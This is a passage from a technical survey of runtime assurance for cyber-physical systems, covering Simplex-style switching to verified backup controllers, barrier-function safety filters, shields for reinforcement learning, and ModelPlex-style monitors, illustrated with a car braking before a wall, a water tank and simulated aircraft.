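An ellipsoid fits badly into a constraint set with corners, and the fit gets worse as the number of variables grows. The largest ball that fits into a cube fills 52% of it, but in six dimensions the figure is only 8%. The method leaves out every corner, whether or not it is dangerous.

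Reachability analysis doesn't require the safe region to have a particular shape. It computes all the states the machine could reach if the primary controller acted for one more interval and the backup then took over. If any of those states breaks a safety rule, the backup has to take over now. The exact set is usually too hard to compute, so the analysis encloses it in a larger, simpler shape. If this shape overlaps with the forbidden states, the module switches to the backup, even if the machine couldn't actually reach any of them.

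Engineers can do these calculations in advance, but then they have to cover every state the machine might be in. With 100 values for each variable, a machine with two variables has 10,000 combinations, and one with six has a trillion. If the computer does the calculations during operation, it only needs to consider the current state, but it has to finish before the next decision. *Real-time reachability for verified simplex design* (2016) combines the two approaches. On an inverted pendulum, the combined method could verify a region more than twice as large as the earlier method could, and the calculation ran on small embedded processors.

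Hobbs and colleagues also describe how to build a larger safe set from a small one. For a car, the small set can be the states where it is stopped in a safe place. For an aircraft that can't stop in the air, it can be a circle clear of obstacles. The decision module simulates the backup controller to check that it would bring the machine into the small set without breaking a rule. *Safe CPS from Unsafe Controllers*, by Mehmood, Bak and colleagues, describes a variant called Black-Box Simplex, in which even the backup controller can be unverified.

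All these methods tend to underestimate the safe set, because an overestimate would invalidate the proof. This causes false alarms, in which the backup interrupts the primary controller unnecessarily. In the extreme case, the module would be safe but useless because it never let the primary act. Sha argues, in Foo's summary, that the backup's safe set should rarely restrict the primary, because a high-performance controller usually keeps the machine stable over a smaller range of states than a controller built for stability. But this argument is about the true ranges. If engineers can prove only a small part of the backup's range safe, the primary may often go beyond that part.

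### When the primary controller gets control back

After the backup takes over, the decision module needs a rule for returning control. With unlatched switching, the primary gets control back as soon as its command passes the check again. With latched switching, the backup keeps control until a separate condition holds. For example, the backup may have to follow its course for a set time or bring the machine to a particular state, or a person may have to look at the problem.

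Suppose the car is at x = −8 with a speed of 3.2 metres per second, and the primary controller keeps requesting full acceleration. With unlatched switching, the car brakes for one second and slows to 2.2 metres per second. The module calculates that a half-second of acceleration would leave h at 0.86, so it allows this. The car speeds up to 2.7 metres per second, and then the module has to switch to the brakes again. If the switch stays latched until the car stops, the car brakes once and comes to rest 2.88 metres from the wall.

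Both versions are safe, but the unlatched one makes the ride unpleasant. Hobbs and colleagues warn that rapid switching, called chatter, can also wear out motors and interrupt other equipment. Latched switching avoids chatter but may keep the primary controller from its task long after the danger has passed. Auto GCAS, a system that stops fighter aircraft from hitting the ground, is latched only until the aircraft is on a course clear of the terrain.

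Designers can also leave a gap between the two thresholds. In the car, the backup could take over when the predicted h fell below 0.5 and give control back only when it rose above 2. The lower threshold also buffers against small errors in the sensors or the model. Another option is to correct the primary's command gradually, as a safety filter does, instead of switching between controllers.

### Protecting the trusted parts

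The proof assumes that the backup controller and the decision module run on time in every cycle. This may be false if they share a computer with the primary controller, because a faulty primary could overwrite their memory or use up all the processor's time in an endless loop.

The 1995 design dealt with both problems in software. Each subsystem normally ran in its own area of memory, which the others could not change. The backup controller had a higher priority than the primary, so the operating system would interrupt the primary whenever the backup had to run. When a subsystem had a backup, all communication with the rest of the system went through that backup, so a faulty primary could not bypass the protection.

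But these measures rely on the operating system, which is a large and usually unverified program. Abdi and colleagues point out that if it crashes, the backup and the decision module can stop running too. The machine is then no longer safe, even if the backup is mathematically correct.

One remedy is to put the trusted parts on separate hardware. Sha describes work on generating a circuit directly from a verified design and loading it onto a programmable chip, where faults in the operating system can't affect it. Bak (2009) also designs the hardware and software together in *Industrial Application of the System-Level Simplex Architecture for Real-Time Embedded System Safety*.

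Abdi and colleagues use a single processor and restart it when something goes wrong. Many small control computers can reload all their software from read-only memory very quickly. If the backup controller can then finish its work before its deadline, the restart does not affect the machine.

A separate hardware device called a watchdog timer triggers the restart, because the software may have crashed. Each time the backup controller finishes its work, it records the time in memory that survives a restart. A small monitoring program checks this record when the backup should have finished. If the record is up to date, the program resets the timer. If the backup is late or the monitoring program has stopped, nothing resets the timer, and it restarts the whole computer.

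The designers have to prove that there is always enough time to repeat the lost work. Abdi and colleagues give an example with three tasks. The first needs 1 unit of processor time in every 3, the second 2 in every 8, and the third 4 in every 22. The processor is busy only about 76% of the time, and all the tasks meet their deadlines. But if the computer restarts just before time 10, even if the restart takes no time, it has to repeat work on all three tasks, and the third misses its deadline at time 22. Their analysis shows designers how to check for such cases, assuming that faults do not come too close together.

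A restart also helps only with faults that stop the trusted programs or make them late. Abdi and colleagues assume that faults never change the backup controller's output or the sensor readings. The watchdog timer would not detect a fault that made the backup send "accelerate" instead of "brake", as long as the command arrived on time.

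## Can the fallback be checked, or the action corrected, at run time?

The classic Simplex architecture works only if engineers can prove the backup controller safe before the machine runs. They have no direct way to do this when the machine's behaviour is far from linear, even if they have a controller that works well on it, such as a neural network.

*The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) lets an unverified controller serve as the backup. The system checks each escape plan the backup produces, instead of requiring proof in advance that the backup always works.

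### How Black-Box Simplex works

The system repeats four steps in every control cycle:

1. The primary controller proposes one command.
2. The backup controller extends this to an escape sequence, which starts with the primary's command and continues with commands meant to keep the machine safe.
3. The decision module simulates the sequence. If the machine would obey the safety rules throughout and for ever afterwards, the module stores the sequence in place of the old one. Otherwise it keeps the old one.
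4. The module sends the first command of the stored sequence to the motors and removes it from the sequence. If only one command is left, the module keeps it and repeats it.

A finite sequence of commands can keep a machine safe indefinitely only if the last command is safe to repeat. For example, a car can pull over and stay stopped.

Suppose the car from the previous section is 8 metres from the wall and moving towards it at 3 metres per second. It receives a new command every half-second, and the primary requests full acceleration. The backup adds seven commands to brake fully and a last one to stay still. The car would stop 25 centimetres from the wall, so the module accepts the sequence and the car accelerates.

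Half a second later, the car is 6.375 metres from the wall, moving at 3.5 metres per second, and the primary requests full acceleration again. After accelerating, the car would need 8 metres to stop but have only 4.5, so no sequence that starts with this command can pass the check. The module sends the first stored braking command instead. If a bug made the backup propose driving into the wall, the module would likewise reject the proposal and continue with the stored sequence.

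Mehmood and colleagues prove two theorems about the design. They call a sequence permanently safe if the machine obeys every rule while following it and then repeating its last command forever. The safety theorem is that if the first stored sequence is permanently safe and the module accepts only permanently safe sequences, the machine never breaks a rule, whatever the two controllers propose.

The proof is by induction. Suppose the stored sequence is permanently safe from the current state. The module either keeps it or replaces it with another permanently safe one. After the machine carries out the first command, the rest of the sequence is permanently safe from the new state, so the same argument applies in the next cycle.

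The safety theorem does not guarantee that the primary ever gets to act. The transparency theorem gives three conditions under which the primary always keeps control:

- after each of the primary's commands, a permanently safe sequence still exists;
- the backup always finds a permanently safe sequence that starts with the primary's command, if there is one;
- the module accepts every permanently safe sequence.

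The first condition means that a sequence exists, the second that the backup finds it, and the third that the module accepts it. The machine then carries out the first command in that sequence, which is the primary's command. Real backups and checks rarely work this well, so engineers have to measure how often the system interferes.

### Simulated robots and fighter aircraft

In the first study, robots started around a circle and had to cross to the opposite side without coming within 1.7 units of each other. Both controllers used model-predictive control, which repeatedly optimises a series of future commands. Mehmood and colleagues made the controllers unreliable by stopping the optimisation early. With seven robots, the backup proposed a sequence at step 11 in which two robots' paths crossed, and the module used the stored sequence instead. With 12 robots, the module rejected a new sequence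 ten times. All the robots still reached their targets, and no two came closer than 1.724 units.

The second study used a detailed model of the F-16 fighter. The backup was a set of neural networks that imitate ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The networks compress a table that takes up hundreds of gigabytes, with a slight loss of accuracy. Most analysis of the system covers encounters between only two aircraft, but Mehmood and colleagues sent larger groups towards the centre of a circle and set a minimum separation of 1,500 feet (457 metres).

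| Aircraft | Closest distance with the networks alone | Closest distance with Black-Box Simplex |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 175 feet | 1,602 feet |
| 4 | 5,342 feet | 1,600 feet |
| 15 | Collision | 1,500.5 feet |

With four aircraft, the networks alone were also safe, but they sent the aircraft on much larger detours than Black-Box Simplex did. Black-Box Simplex intervened only as much as the limit required. Without being programmed to, the 15 aircraft ended up flying in a pattern similar to a roundabout.

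Checking the sequences for seven robots took about 2 milliseconds, even when the check allowed for disturbances. The aircraft simulation ran about 55 times faster than real time for each aircraft. Simulating a minute of flight for 15 aircraft one after another would take about 16 seconds, which is too long because the system chose new commands every 2 seconds. Simulating them in parallel would take just over a second. If a check runs out of time, the module uses the stored sequence, so a slow computer makes the system more cautious without making it less safe.

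### What engineers still have to trust

Black-Box Simplex still depends on the model, because the module checks each sequence in simulation. It also needs a safe sequence before the first cycle. The robots could stay where they were because they started at rest, and the aircraft could fly in separate circles.

The check must also be correct. In the robot study, the module simulated the escape sequence and tested whether the robots' final directions of travel would cross. If they did not, it ruled out any future collision. But two robots on parallel paths 1 unit apart pass this test, and if the one behind is faster, it will come within 1.7 units of the other as it overtakes. This did not happen in the reported runs, where the backup steered the robots outwards from the centre. A sound check would have calculated the smallest future distance between each pair of robots.

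### Changing a command as little as possible

Simplex either carries out the primary's command or replaces it. A safety filter can instead change the command by just enough to keep the machine safe. Many filters use a control barrier function, a quantity h that is at least zero throughout the safe set and negative outside it. The filter allows only commands that satisfy

rate of change of h ≥ −αh,

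where α is a positive number that the designer chooses. Among these commands, it selects the one closest to the primary's.

The condition lets h fall quickly while h is large but forces it to level off as it approaches zero. If h starts at h₀, it is at least h₀e^(−αt) after time t, so it never becomes negative.

For the car, h = −2x − v², where x is its position, with the wall at 0, and v is its speed. If u is the acceleration, h changes at a rate of −2v(1 + u). At x = −8 and v = 3, h is 7, and with α = 1 the condition becomes

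−6(1 + u) ≥ −7, so u ≤ 1/6.

If the primary controller's output is full acceleration (1 m/s²), the filter reduces it to about 0.17 m/s². The Simplex switch would allow full acceleration here and then brake fully half a second later. At 3.2 m/s, the switch would brake fully at once, while the filter would brake at only 0.1 m/s².

The choice of α determines how cautious the filter is. With α = 2, it would allow full acceleration at 3 metres per second. With α = 0.5, it would make the car brake at about 0.42, although the car is in no immediate danger.

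The guarantee depends on the filter correcting the command continuously. If the computer holds the acceleration at 1/6 for half a second, h falls to 3.45, below the 4.25 that the formula guarantees. The car is still safe, but designers generally need frequent updates or an extra margin.

Hobbs and colleagues recommend filters to avoid chatter (rapid switching between controllers). Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues warn in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) that filters can chatter too, because small fluctuations near the edge of the safe set can repeatedly turn a constraint on and off. In the car example, the limit on acceleration changes smoothly with position and speed, so a small sensor error changes the command only slightly. A filter with several constraints, or one that ignores some of them in certain states, may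 behave less smoothly.

Filters have two other difficulties. For many machines, finding the closest safe command is a simple optimisation problem, but for others it is hard to guarantee that the computer will solve it in time. There may also be no safe command, as when a car has to brake at 0.8 or more to avoid a wall but at no more than 0.5 to avoid being hit by the lorry behind. If the wall is the only hazard, full braking always satisfies the condition, but engineers have to prove separately for each machine that some command always will. Jäger and colleagues say that finding a valid barrier function for a nonlinear machine with limited motors is an open problem.

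Blending avoids the optimisation by taking a weighted average of the two controllers' commands and giving the backup more weight as the system nears danger. But an average of two safe commands can be unsafe. If the primary steers left around a tree and the backup steers right, the average may lead straight into it.

### Shields for separate actions

Filters suit commands that can vary smoothly, such as acceleration. Many machines instead choose from a few separate actions, such as opening or closing a valve. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues developed a counterpart to the filter for these machines, called a shield, in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017). They designed it for reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward.

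Their example is a 100-litre water tank that must never overflow or run dry. When the valve is open, between 1 and 2 litres flow in every second. Between 0 and 1 litres flow out. To limit wear, the valve must stay open or closed for at least three seconds after each change.

The rules require the level to stay below 100 litres, so the shield forbids opening the valve above 93 litres. If the program opened it at 94 litres, as many as 6 litres could flow in before it could close the valve, filling the tank. Similarly, the shield forbids closing the valve below 4 litres, because the tank could lose 3 litres before the valve can open again.

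To build a shield, engineers write down the safety rules and a simplified model of the environment with finitely many states. A program treats these as a game in which the machine chooses actions and the environment can respond in any way the model allows. The program finds all the states from which the machine can follow the rules forever, however the environment responds. These states form the safe set, and the shield allows an action only if every possible response leads to another state in the set. For the tank, the game has 602 states, and the program built the shield in less than a second.

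The shield can give the learning program a list of safe actions to choose from, or it can replace the program's choice if that choice is unsafe. Alshiekh and colleagues prove that a shield blocks only actions that could lead to a violation in some environment consistent with the model. But a crude model can allow environments that could never occur, so the shield can block harmless actions.

In a simulated driving task, the program with a shield never hit a wall and learned faster than the one without, which was still hitting walls at the end of training. In the tank example, where the energy needed for heating depends on the water level, programs learned the best way to operate the valve with or without a shield, but much sooner with one. In an Atari submarine game, the shield prevented violations without changing how well the program learned. These tasks had simple safety rules, and in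 the game the shield read the oxygen level and other facts directly from the simulator, whereas a real submarine would have to get this information another way.

### Returning control and learning from mistakes

If a shield or a backup corrects a program during training, the program may never learn to avoid the mistakes. Phan, Grosu and colleagues demonstrated this on an inverted pendulum in *Neural Simplex Architecture* (2019). They trained some neural networks on the safe commands that replaced unsafe ones, and others on the unsafe commands themselves, with a large penalty attached. Then they removed the protection and ran each network from 1,000 starting states. The networks trained on the replacements issued an unsafe command in every run, and the networks trained with penalties never did. This result matters if designers want the primary controller to need fewer corrections. It does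 not count against using a shield permanently, and Alshiekh and colleagues say that their shield must stay on after training.

Phan and colleagues propose Neural Simplex, which keeps the verified backup of the classic architecture and retrains the primary while the backup is in control. In each cycle, the system calculates what the primary would have done, simulates the result for one step and uses it as a training example. It does not train the primary to copy the backup, because the primary might then become just as slow and cautious.

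Control returns to the primary when a simulation shows that the primary would not trigger another switch soon, or when the machine is far enough from danger. For example, when a simulated rover was moving at top speed, the backup took over if the next step would bring an obstacle within 0.41 metres. The primary regained control only when the nearest obstacle was at least 0.81 metres away.

Phan and colleagues ran the rover from 10,000 random starting points among 12 obstacles. The backup had to take over in 456 runs, which led to about 71,000 small updates of the primary. They then tested the primary without the backup on 1,000 starting points:

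| | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Would have triggered the backup | 100 | 8 |
| Ran out of time | 35 | 22 |
| Reached the target | 865 | 970 |

Three million more steps of ordinary training helped less than these 71,000 updates, probably because the updates concentrated on situations where the primary had gone wrong. The obstacles were in the same places during training and testing, so the results show improvement only on an obstacle layout used in training. There were also eight failures in 1,000 runs, so the rover would still need its backup.

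The second study simulated an artificial pancreas, which gives insulin to people with diabetes. The pump cannot remove insulin it has delivered, so the backup can only turn the pump off, and must do so before the patient's blood sugar starts to fall too far. Phan and colleagues deliberately used a poorly trained primary controller. It triggered the backup in 250 of the first 400 runs and, after retraining, in none of the remaining 9,600.

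The simulations used for retraining require computing time and an accurate model. *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture for Systems with Approximate and Hybrid Dynamics* (2022) describes a less demanding method, in which the primary learns from the backup's commands and their actual results. The reinforcement-learning algorithm uses the rewards from these commands, so the primary does not simply imitate the backup.

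### Several backups

Jäger and colleagues combined two backups with different strengths on a delivery robot that had to stay within 1 metre of its path. One could recover from more states, while the other usually recovered faster.

Each backup has a separate safe set for each range of bends in the path. Calculating these sets took about 100 minutes on a laptop. During a journey, the decision module combines only the sets that apply to the bends ahead, so it doesn't have to stop the primary on a straight path because of a danger that exists only on sharp bends. The primary keeps control as long as at least one backup could recover from the predicted state. During a recovery, the module can also switch from the slower backup to the faster one.

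In 1,000 simulated runs with each arrangement, the robot never exceeded its 1-metre limit. With both backups available, the primary kept control until the robot was 0.44 metres off its path on average, compared with 0.41 for the slower backup alone and 0.39 for the faster one.

Over more than 81,000 decisions on the real robot, the module took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 at worst, well within the 50 milliseconds between commands. Looking one step ahead had been enough in the simulation, but on the real robot it led to violations with every arrangement, because the robot did not respond exactly as the model predicted. Jäger and colleagues therefore made the module look further ahead.

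| Look-ahead | Slower backup alone | Faster backup alone | Both backups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 seconds | 16 interventions, 10 violations | 20 interventions, 9 violations | 12 interventions, 8 violations |
| 0.5 seconds | 41 interventions, 0 violations | 45 interventions, 0 violations | 43 interventions, 3 violations |
| 0.75 seconds | 25 interventions, 0 violations | 21 interventions, 0 violations | 24 interventions, 0 violations |

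These are totals for three circular tracks, where the researchers deliberately made the primary steer the wrong way. The number of faults varied between tests, so the intervention counts do not show which arrangement was the least intrusive. With a look-ahead of half a second, only the arrangement with two backups broke the limit, when the module switched directly to the faster backup. An extra backup gives the primary more freedom but adds a decision that can go wrong.

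In a more realistic test, the primary controller was a neural network trained on a person's driving. With a look-ahead of 0.6 seconds, the backups took over three times in three runs, not counting the start and finish. No intervention lasted more than 1.05 seconds, and the robot stayed within 0.42 metres of its path.

### Cooperation between the two sides

In most Simplex designs, the trusted side doesn't use information from the untrusted side. A car's trusted obstacle detector may therefore brake for a parked car in the next lane, because it has no data on where the lanes are. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) lets the two sides exchange information.

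When the primary proposes an unsafe action, the trusted side returns the violated constraint and requests another action. It checks the new proposal and brakes if that is also unsafe. This preserves the safety guarantee because the car carries out only actions that pass the check or the trusted side's own safe action. In simulations with an undetected obstacle in the car's lane, the car found a way round it and completed the run in 29 of 39 trials.

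In the other direction, the trusted side receives lane positions from a neural network. It brakes for obstacles in the car's own lane, releases the accelerator for those in adjacent lanes and ignores the rest. Bansal and colleagues tested this in ten runs with an obstacle in a neighbouring lane. The car completed seven, compared with one for the earlier design, which did not use lane positions. The car hit nothing with either design. The two kinds of communication have not yet run together in one car, and the tests did not measure the delays they cause.

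Using the network's lane positions is riskier than asking for a new proposal, because nothing checks them. Bansal and colleagues allow using the network's output only for functions that are independent of obstacle detection, meaning neither uses the other's output. They point out that a car needs correct lane positions to drive safely anyway, so the old guarantee did not cover lane errors either.

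The extra information can still make a system failure more likely when both functions fail. Suppose each fault has a 50% chance of spreading to any component that uses the faulty output. By their formulas, the chance of a system failure is then 50% for the earlier design, 62.5% for the cooperative one and 75% for a car with no trusted side. Double faults may also be more common than they would be if the two functions were independent. In the lane experiment, one neural network produced both outputs from the same cameras and laser scanner, so glare or heavy rain could affect both.

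### How the designs compare

| Design | Computing during operation | Main causes of unnecessary intervention | What engineers must verify beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classic Simplex | Low if they have calculated the safe set in advance | A safe set that is smaller than necessary | The backup, its safe set and the decision module |
| Black-Box Simplex | High, because it simulates a full escape sequence in each cycle | A backup that misses safe sequences, or a check that runs out of time | The check and the first sequence |
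| Barrier-function filter | An optimisation problem in each cycle | A small safe set or a low α | The barrier function, and that a safe command always exists |
| Shield | Very low | A crude model of the environment | The safety rules, the model and the program that builds the shield |
| Several backups | Low, after hours of calculation in advance | Safe sets that are smaller than necessary | Every backup and the rules for switching between them |
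| Cooperative Simplex | Not reported | A primary that replans too late | The trusted detector, the safe action and the independence of shared information |

Neural Simplex needs the same verification as classic Simplex, plus computing time for retraining.

For a small robot with a slow processor, Jäger and colleagues favour Simplex with safe sets calculated in advance. Calculating the sets in advance becomes impractical for a system as large as the one Black-Box Simplex handled in simulation, which had 15 aircraft and 240 variables in total. Jäger and colleagues based their comparison on published work. They did not run filters, blending or Black-Box Simplex on their own robot, so the comparison does not show how much performance each design would lose on the same task.

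## What if the model behind the safety proof is wrong?

All the designs in that comparison rely on a model of how the machine responds to commands. In the example of the car and the wall, the decision module allowed half a second of full acceleration, which left the car 6.375 metres from the wall and moving at 3.5 metres per second. With brakes that decelerate it at 1 m/s², it would stop 25 centimetres short of the wall.

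Suppose the brakes are worn and slow the car by only 0.8 m/s². It now needs 3.5²/(2 × 0.8) = 7.66 metres to stop, so it hits the wall at about 1.4 m/s. The crash happens because one of the proof's assumptions, that the brakes give 1 m/s², is false. The proof's reasoning is still valid, the module follows its rule, and the backup brakes as hard as it can.

Worn brakes can stay hidden for months if the primary controller never brakes hard. The fault then first shows up when the car needs its backup, so somebody has to test the backup beforehand. For example, the car could brake fully at 2 metres per second with 20 metres to spare. Suppose that after half a second it is moving at 1.6 metres per second instead of the expected 1.5. The brakes are weak, but the test is still safe because the car needs only another 1.6 metres to stop. A test on a dry road does not show how the brakes will perform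 on a wet one.

A backup can also depend on other parts of the machine. *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2017) describes a rover with one controller that chooses destinations and another that steers. When the battery runs low, the backup for choosing destinations sends the rover to the last power station it visited. This works only if the journey back uses no more energy than the journey out. The backup for steering guarantees that, but the primary steering controller might take a longer route. The two components therefore have to switch to their backups together. Phan and colleagues proved that under this rule the rover never runs out of power.

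### Proving safety for a range of conditions

One remedy is to prove the car safe for every braking strength in a range. Hobbs and colleagues describe the general approach, which replaces a model that predicts one next state with one that allows for several. The safe set then has to be robust, meaning that the backup can keep the machine within the rules under any condition the model allows.

For brakes that give between 0.8 and 1 m/s², the worst case is 0.8. The condition for the safe set changes from −2x − v² ≥ 0 to −1.6x − v² ≥ 0, where x is the car's position, with the wall at 0, and v is its speed. The cost is that the car has to drive more slowly. These are the limits at 8 metres from the wall:

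| Weakest braking that the proof covers | Highest safe speed | Highest speed at which the module allows half a second of full acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| 1 m/s² | 4.00 m/s | 3.06 m/s |
| 0.8 m/s² | 3.58 m/s | 2.73 m/s |
| 0.4 m/s² | 2.53 m/s | 1.86 m/s |

A proof that covers weak brakes imposes the same limits on a car with good brakes. If the proof covers braking as weak as 0.4 m/s², the module blocks full acceleration at 2 metres per second, although a car with good brakes could accelerate for half a second and still stop 3.75 metres from the wall. If a car's brakes give only 0.3 m/s², the proof no longer applies.

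Errors in sensors, clocks and motors add to the cost. Mitsch and Platzer (2016), in *ModelPlex*, work this out for a water tank that must not overflow. If the tank has room for m − x more litres and the next decision is at most ε seconds away, a safe inflow is at most (m − x)/ε. Now suppose that the level sensor can be wrong by u litres, the real inflow can be up to d times the commanded one, and the clock can run slow by a fraction c. The limit becomes

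(m − x − u)(1 − c)/(dε).

If the sensor measures room for 1 litre and decisions are 2 seconds apart, the original limit is 0.5 litres per second. Allowing for a sensor error of 0.1 litres, a flow error of 10% and a clock error of 5% reduces the limit to 0.39.

### Checking each change against the model

The other remedy is to monitor the assumptions while the machine runs. Mitsch and Platzer's ModelPlex method generates monitors from the model used in the safety proof.

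ModelPlex checks whether each change from one observation to the next fits the model, because an alarm raised only after the machine has left its safe set comes too late.

In each cycle of the car model, the controller chooses an acceleration u, which must be either full braking (−1) or a value that keeps the car in the safe set until the next decision. The car then moves for at most 0.5 seconds, during which its position changes at rate v and its speed at rate u. The speed never falls below zero.

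Suppose the sensors measured position x and speed v at the last check, and x⁺ and v⁺ now. The monitor has to determine whether any run of the model leads from the old state to the new one. That would be slow to work out while driving, so a theorem prover simplifies the question beforehand:

1. The full model repeats the cycle indefinitely, but it is enough to check one cycle at a time.
2. The equations of motion have an exact solution, so the program can replace them with formulas for the new speed and position.
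3. The acceleration and the duration no longer have to be unknowns, because the monitor can use the command that the controller sent and the time that has passed, t.

This leaves the following conditions, which need only simple arithmetic:

- u is a permitted command;
- t is between 0 and 0.5;
- v and v⁺ are at least 0;
- v⁺ = v + ut;
- x⁺ = x + vt + ut²/2.

In the braking test, the car's initial speed v is 2, its acceleration u is −1 and the elapsed time t is 0.5, so its new speed v⁺ should be 1.5. Its actual speed is 1.6, so the monitor raises the alarm.

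With real sensors, the two equations would almost never hold exactly, so this monitor would raise the alarm all the time. Mitsch and Platzer therefore derive the monitor from a model that includes the expected errors. Allowing for larger errors makes the monitor more tolerant, but the limits on commands become stricter. If each speed reading can be wrong by 0.05 metres per second, the measured change in speed can be wrong by 0.1. That is as large as the effect of the weak brakes after half a second, so the monitor can't yet distinguish the fault from sensor error. After a full second the effect is 0.2, which sensor error alone cannot explain.

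### What ModelPlex proves, and when its alarm is too late

ModelPlex has three kinds of monitor, and Mitsch and Platzer prove a theorem about each:

| Monitor | When it runs | What follows if the check passes |
|---|---|---|
| Model monitor | At the start of each cycle | If every change so far has passed, the machine has obeyed the safety rules at every observation |
| Controller monitor | Before a command reaches the motors | The safety proof covers this command |
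| Prediction monitor | Before a command reaches the motors | The machine stays in its safe set until the next check, even if its motion differs from the model by up to a stated amount |

The model monitor can detect a fault only after it has affected the machine's motion. When the car is 6.375 metres from the wall, its motion has matched the model because it has not braked yet. Half a second after it starts braking, its speed is 3.1 metres per second instead of the predicted 3, so the monitor correctly raises an alarm. But the car is now 4.725 metres from the wall and needs 6 metres to stop.

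A prediction monitor that allowed for an error of 0.2 m/s² in the car's acceleration could have prevented the crash. When the car was 8 metres from the wall and moving at 3 m/s, a request for full acceleration might have produced 1.2 m/s², taking the car to 3.6 m/s at 6.35 metres from the wall. Even good brakes would then need 6.48 metres to stop it. The monitor would therefore have rejected the command, and the car would have stopped about 2.4 metres from the wall, even with its weak brakes.

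This guarantee lasts only until the next check. After that, the car's safety depends on whether its backup works with weak brakes, so designers still need a robust safe set. If they can't bound how far the machine might deviate from the model, no monitor can guarantee safety.

Mitsch and Platzer simulated the water tank with a controller that acted every 2 seconds. At 4 seconds, the controller monitor rejected an unsafe command and the tank drained instead. Between 12 and 14 seconds, extra water flowed in at 0.05 litres per second. The controller monitor could not detect this because the command was permitted. The model monitor detected it at 14 seconds, and the extra inflow was small enough that draining the tank still prevented an overflow.

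The program automatically generated controller monitors for the tank, a cruise control, a robot and a speed-limit system in 0.3 to 23 seconds. These monitors were small, containing between 12 and 163 arithmetic, comparison and logical operations. Prediction monitors were harder to produce. The researchers generated one only for the tank, and had to do some of the steps by hand.

*ModelPlex* left translating these formulas into machine code to later work. In *VeriPhy*, Bohrer, Tan and colleagues (2018) connected the proof about the model to the program that runs on the machine, and tested the result on ordinary robot hardware. The robot's surroundings may still not match the model, so the monitors check this during operation. *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) extends ModelPlex to machines that can't measure their whole state.

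### A drone that must stay near its planned path

ModelPlex needs equations for the machine's motion. Desai, Dreossi and Seshia had no such equations for their drone, so they learned the limits of its behaviour from recorded flights (*Combining Model Checking and Runtime Verification for Safe Robotics*, 2017).

Researchers first tested a drone's planning software with model checking, which systematically explores the situations a program can reach. To make this practical, they assumed that when commanded to fly to a point, the drone would stay within a tube around the straight line to that point and arrive within a set time. The planner kept these tubes clear of obstacles.

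To find out how wide the tubes had to be, Desai and colleagues fitted a formula to more than 1,000 simulated flights, using the length and direction of each flight. For a level flight of 10 metres, the formula gives a radius of about 1.7 metres. A wider tube would make the assumption more likely to hold, but the planner would have to reject routes through narrow gaps.

The drone flew 50 times around a tilted figure of eight to test the formula. In two of those flights, it left its tubes or arrived late. The limits therefore described normal flight well but were not guarantees, and the drone needed a monitor to detect the exceptions.

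For each new plan, the software creates a monitor that calculates how close the drone is to breaking the assumption. The value is positive while the assumption holds and negative once it fails, so a falling value can serve as an early warning. In one simulated flight, the monitor detected two stretches where the drone had strayed too far from its path. Desai and colleagues suggest using the warning to trigger a corrective action, but did not measure how often the action would come in time.

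Their experiments also show how a test can rest on the same false assumption as the program it tests. Model checking found within minutes that the drone could take off with a low battery. Simulated flights had missed this bug because the simulator always started with a full battery. All the flights were simulated, although the simulator ran the real autopilot software.

### Assumptions that a monitor can only estimate

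Sensor data often cannot show whether an assumption is true, so a monitor can only estimate how likely it is. If a proof needs several assumptions, the system has to combine the estimates. *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions* (Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues, 2021) studies how to do this for machines controlled by neural networks.

Suppose a proof needs two assumptions, and monitors give them a 90% and an 80% chance of holding. If the assumptions fail independently, the chance that both hold is 0.9 × 0.8 = 72%. Without independence, it could be anywhere from 70% to 80%. Averaging is riskier because it can hide a failure. The average of 99% and 10% is about 55%, but the chance that both assumptions hold is at most 10%.

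This calculation is useful only if the monitors are well calibrated, meaning that assumptions given 90% confidence hold about 90% of the time. The assumptions must also matter for safety. If engineers had verified a controller only for perfect sensors, the monitor would report a failed assumption on every real journey, including the safe ones.

Ruchkin and colleagues tested the method on two simulated machines. The first was a car with a weak engine, which had to drive up the opposite slope to gather speed and then reach the top of a hill within 110 steps. One assumption concerned its starting position and sensor errors. The other was that the car moved as the model predicted, which was false on the steeper of the two hills tested. The second machine was an underwater vehicle that had to stay between 10 and 50 metres from a pipeline. The assumptions were that its position and heading were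 within the verified range and that it moved as predicted. In a third of the runs, one of its fins could jam.

When at least one assumption was false, the car succeeded 18% of the time and the underwater vehicle 6% of the time. A false assumption was therefore a strong sign of danger. The table shows how well the monitors separated safe from unsafe runs, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

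| Monitor | Car (2,002 runs) | Underwater vehicle (194 runs) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting conditions or current position only | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| Motion only | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| Product of both | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| Bayesian combination, fitted to data from both monitors together | 0.76 | 0.92 |

Combining the monitors helped in both studies, but the resulting probabilities were not very accurate. The product's probabilities differed from the actual frequency of safe outcomes by an average of 13 percentage points for the car and 11 for the underwater vehicle. The Bayesian combination's probabilities were further off in both studies, despite its high score for the underwater vehicle.

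The researchers also tried to make the monitors more cautious. For the car, this lowered the motion monitor's confidence on average, but its predictions above 90% became more overconfident. Those predictions would lead a decision module to leave the primary controller in charge. Ruchkin and colleagues therefore suggest using the combined confidence as an early warning rather than to make the final decision about safety.

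### Replacing the primary controller

The classic Simplex argument lets engineers replace the primary controller without a new proof, but it assumes that the decision module has access to the machine's true state. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (Wan, Xie and colleagues, 2026) examines what the argument requires when the module has only uncertain sensor data.

They warn against a common way of checking proposals. Suppose a statistical test wrongly accepts 5% of unsafe actions. If the primary controller proposes one unsafe action, the chance of accepting it is 5%. But many planners generate several proposals, or try again after a rejection. With 10 unsafe proposals and independent errors, the chance that the test accepts at least one is

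1 − 0.95¹⁰ = 40%.

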